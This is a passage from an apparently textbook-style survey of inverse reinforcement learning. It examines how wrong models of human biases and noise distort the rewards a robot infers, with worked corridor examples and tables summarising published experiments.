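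Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café. The paper gives a 95% interval of ±7 points, but ±7 is one standard error for 50 answers. The correct interval is about ±14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The person in the example was also invented, so an inference that agrees with these answers isn't thereby shown to be correct. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that people readily explain choices by temptation or false beliefs. In another test, 120 participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

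A person's bias can even help the robot infer the reward, if the robot knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the robot which reward is larger. But a robot that didn't know about the optimism could misjudge how much the person values that reward.

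### Why a preference for simple explanations isn't enough

Adding more and more possible biases eventually removes the connection between behaviour and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The likelihood of a reward then depends on a prior over planners:

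p(D | r) = Σ p(D | r, planner) p(planner)

The methods described so far assign all the probability to one planner or one narrow family of planners. Without such a restriction, any reward can explain any policy. In the corridor, someone who always heads for A may want to be there and plan well, may hate A and always choose the worst action for themselves, or may want nothing and move left out of habit. If these explanations predict the same action everywhere, no demonstration can change the odds between them.

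It seems natural to favour the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward, and argue as follows:

1. Any correct explanation yields the person's policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore barely more complex than the simplest explanation.
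2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a useless explanation, such as "the person wants nothing and follows this policy".
3. The useless explanation is therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a short instruction, so a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures that the explanation of human behavior we would accept is considerably more complex than the simplest ones that fit, because it has to specify people's many biases in detail. The paper's results cover finite-horizon tasks as well as discounted ones. If the robot knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

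The argument is strongest as a warning against learning everything from behaviour. An explanation is "short" only up to a constant that depends on the programming language and can be arbitrarily large. The claim that the true explanation is more complex rests on informal evidence, such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people regularly agree about what others want. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely rewards and reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. The practical question is how weak these assumptions can be.

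### What weak assumptions about people buy

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out the reversed reward, so they also assume either that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

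The method models the planner as a neural network that imitates value iteration. If the rewards are known for some tasks, it first trains the network on those tasks, then infers the rewards in the others. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The tests used 14-by-14 grids and twelve simulated demonstrators. Six had no noise, one each of optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive about temptation, and sophisticated about temptation. The other six were the same types with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a robot earned when it planned to maximize the inferred reward. The first two columns are averages of the published results, calculated separately for demonstrators with and without noise.

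| Planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, person assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, person assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning with a fixed model | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

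Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's planning errors far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. This holds without noise, where exact planning with a fixed model did better for all six demonstrators than the method given some rewards. With noise, however, the learned planner did better for five of the six, often by a wide margin, so a wrong fixed model can be worse than an imperfect learned one.

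The fifth row also shows that a method can predict held-out behaviour well even when the reward it infers is almost worthless on its own. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, this method's planner and reward together predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, the best result of any method, compared with 63.6% for starting near optimal. Even the successful methods used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for a different grid, so the study doesn't show that a robot could learn someone's biases from a few hours of watching.

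### Which errors are harmless

Some false models of the demonstrator do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies discounted problems with unlimited data, where the robot infers a reward that would produce the observed policy if its model were true. Skalse and Abate call the model's error harmless if this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

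Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, moving reward between possible next states without changing any action's average reward, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number. A false model of the person's behavior is therefore harmless when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

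A wrong β does no harm if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because it then changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The candidate reward functions must include one at the right scale, though, and a short list like the corridor's may not. Rescaling also fails to correct the error if the person's β changes during the task, for example because they hurry near the deadline.

### How much a wrong model can cost

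Most errors in the human model will do some harm, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one, both for methods that return the single best-fitting reward.

The discouraging result assumes that the person chooses from a continuous range of actions. However little the person is allowed to differ from the model, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

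The encouraging result assumes that the log probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

The average is over the states the person visits. A better model of the person therefore lowers the bound on the error proportionally. But strong concavity requires every change in the reward parameters to affect behaviour. In the corridor, adding a constant to all four cells has no effect, so c is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error until we fix that constant. Boltzmann choice can also violate concavity, as we saw when counting the posterior's peaks.

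Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when the person is short-sighted, with a lower discount factor than the robot assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the bound is 720. The KL divergence between any policy and a uniform guess among four actions is at most 1.39, so the bound is far too loose to use as an estimate.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. In three gridworlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the size of the bias. The researchers then collected spacecraft landing attempts from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained one policy to imitate all ten and mixed it into a near-optimal model of the person to infer where the landing pad was. The error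 in the pad's position fell smoothly as they mixed in more of the policy.

This result is encouraging, but the improved model was built to contain the right answer. Real improvements may not move a model directly towards how people behave. The test also had only one unknown reward parameter and used a pooled imitation of ten people rather than each person's own behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that squared error is the wrong measure because two rewards can be close in squared error but rank policies in opposite orders, or be far apart but rank them identically. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores shaping and scale, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their analysis covers discounted problems.

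Part of the disagreement comes from people who barely care about the outcome. Suppose being at A is worth 0.01 to one person and −0.01 to another, with β = 1. At B with three steps left, they go left with probabilities 0.337 and 0.331, so a tiny error in the model could make the robot confuse them. Their rewards are as far apart as possible in Skalse and Abate's measure but almost the same by squared error, and neither person would lose much from the mistake. For the short-sighted person in the corridor, however, the model's predictions for θ3 are 0.43 away from the person's behaviour, which is a large error by any of these measures.

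### Remedies and what they cost

**A wider model of the person.** Suppose the robot assigns equal prior probability to the person looking one step ahead and three steps ahead. After ten steps to the left, the posterior probabilities of θ1, θ2 and θ3 are 0.838, 0.001 and 0.161, so θ3 is still possible. But ten left steps in a row would be unusual for a short-sighted person. After 50 observations in the proportions typical of a short-sighted person, the short-sighted explanation is about 30 times as probable as a far-sighted person with θ1, and θ1 and θ3 are almost equally probable.

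This remedy needs no extra planning if the reward is the same at every step, because backward induction has already computed the Q-values for every shorter horizon. Other biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, need new planning runs for each value of the bias. Each bias the robot adds to its model of the human also makes it harder to tell unusual wishes from poor planning.

**Inferring β.** *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* draws β from its prior together with the reward at each step of the sampler, so each new pair still needs a planning run. In the corridor, inferring β slows the robot's mistake but doesn't prevent it. If the robot assumes the person has three steps in view, the β that best fits the short-sighted person is 0.58 for θ1 and zero for the other two candidates, and θ1 still fits best. The robot needs about 68 typical observations, instead of 19, to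 reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against θ3.

The robot can flatten the likelihood by raising it to a power below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With a power of 0.2, ten steps to the left count as two, and the posterior is 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. Flattening suits repeated actions that share one cause, such as short-sightedness. However, at this power the robot needs five times as much data when its model is right, and with enough data it still becomes certain of the wrong reward when its model is wrong.

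**Other kinds of evidence.** The robot can ask whether the person would rather spend one step in A or in D, which they can answer without planning. If they answer by Boltzmann choice with β = 1, each choice of D multiplies the odds of θ3 against θ1 by 2.7, so ten choices of D cancel ten moves to the left. Watching the person at C when three steps remain is more efficient, because five moves to the right are enough to make θ3 the more probable reward. Both methods take up the person's time, and the robot needs a separate model of errors in the answers to its questions.

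Testing the model of the person directly may be easier. The designer could pay someone 1 for each step that ends in A and 2 for each that ends in D, then watch their first move from B. Someone who plans three steps goes right 67% of the time, compared with 21% for someone who looks one step ahead. If the person looks one step ahead, ten typical first moves would favour that model by about 75 to 1. The robot could then use the favoured model when the reward is unknown, provided the person values the payments as intended and plans the same way in both tasks.
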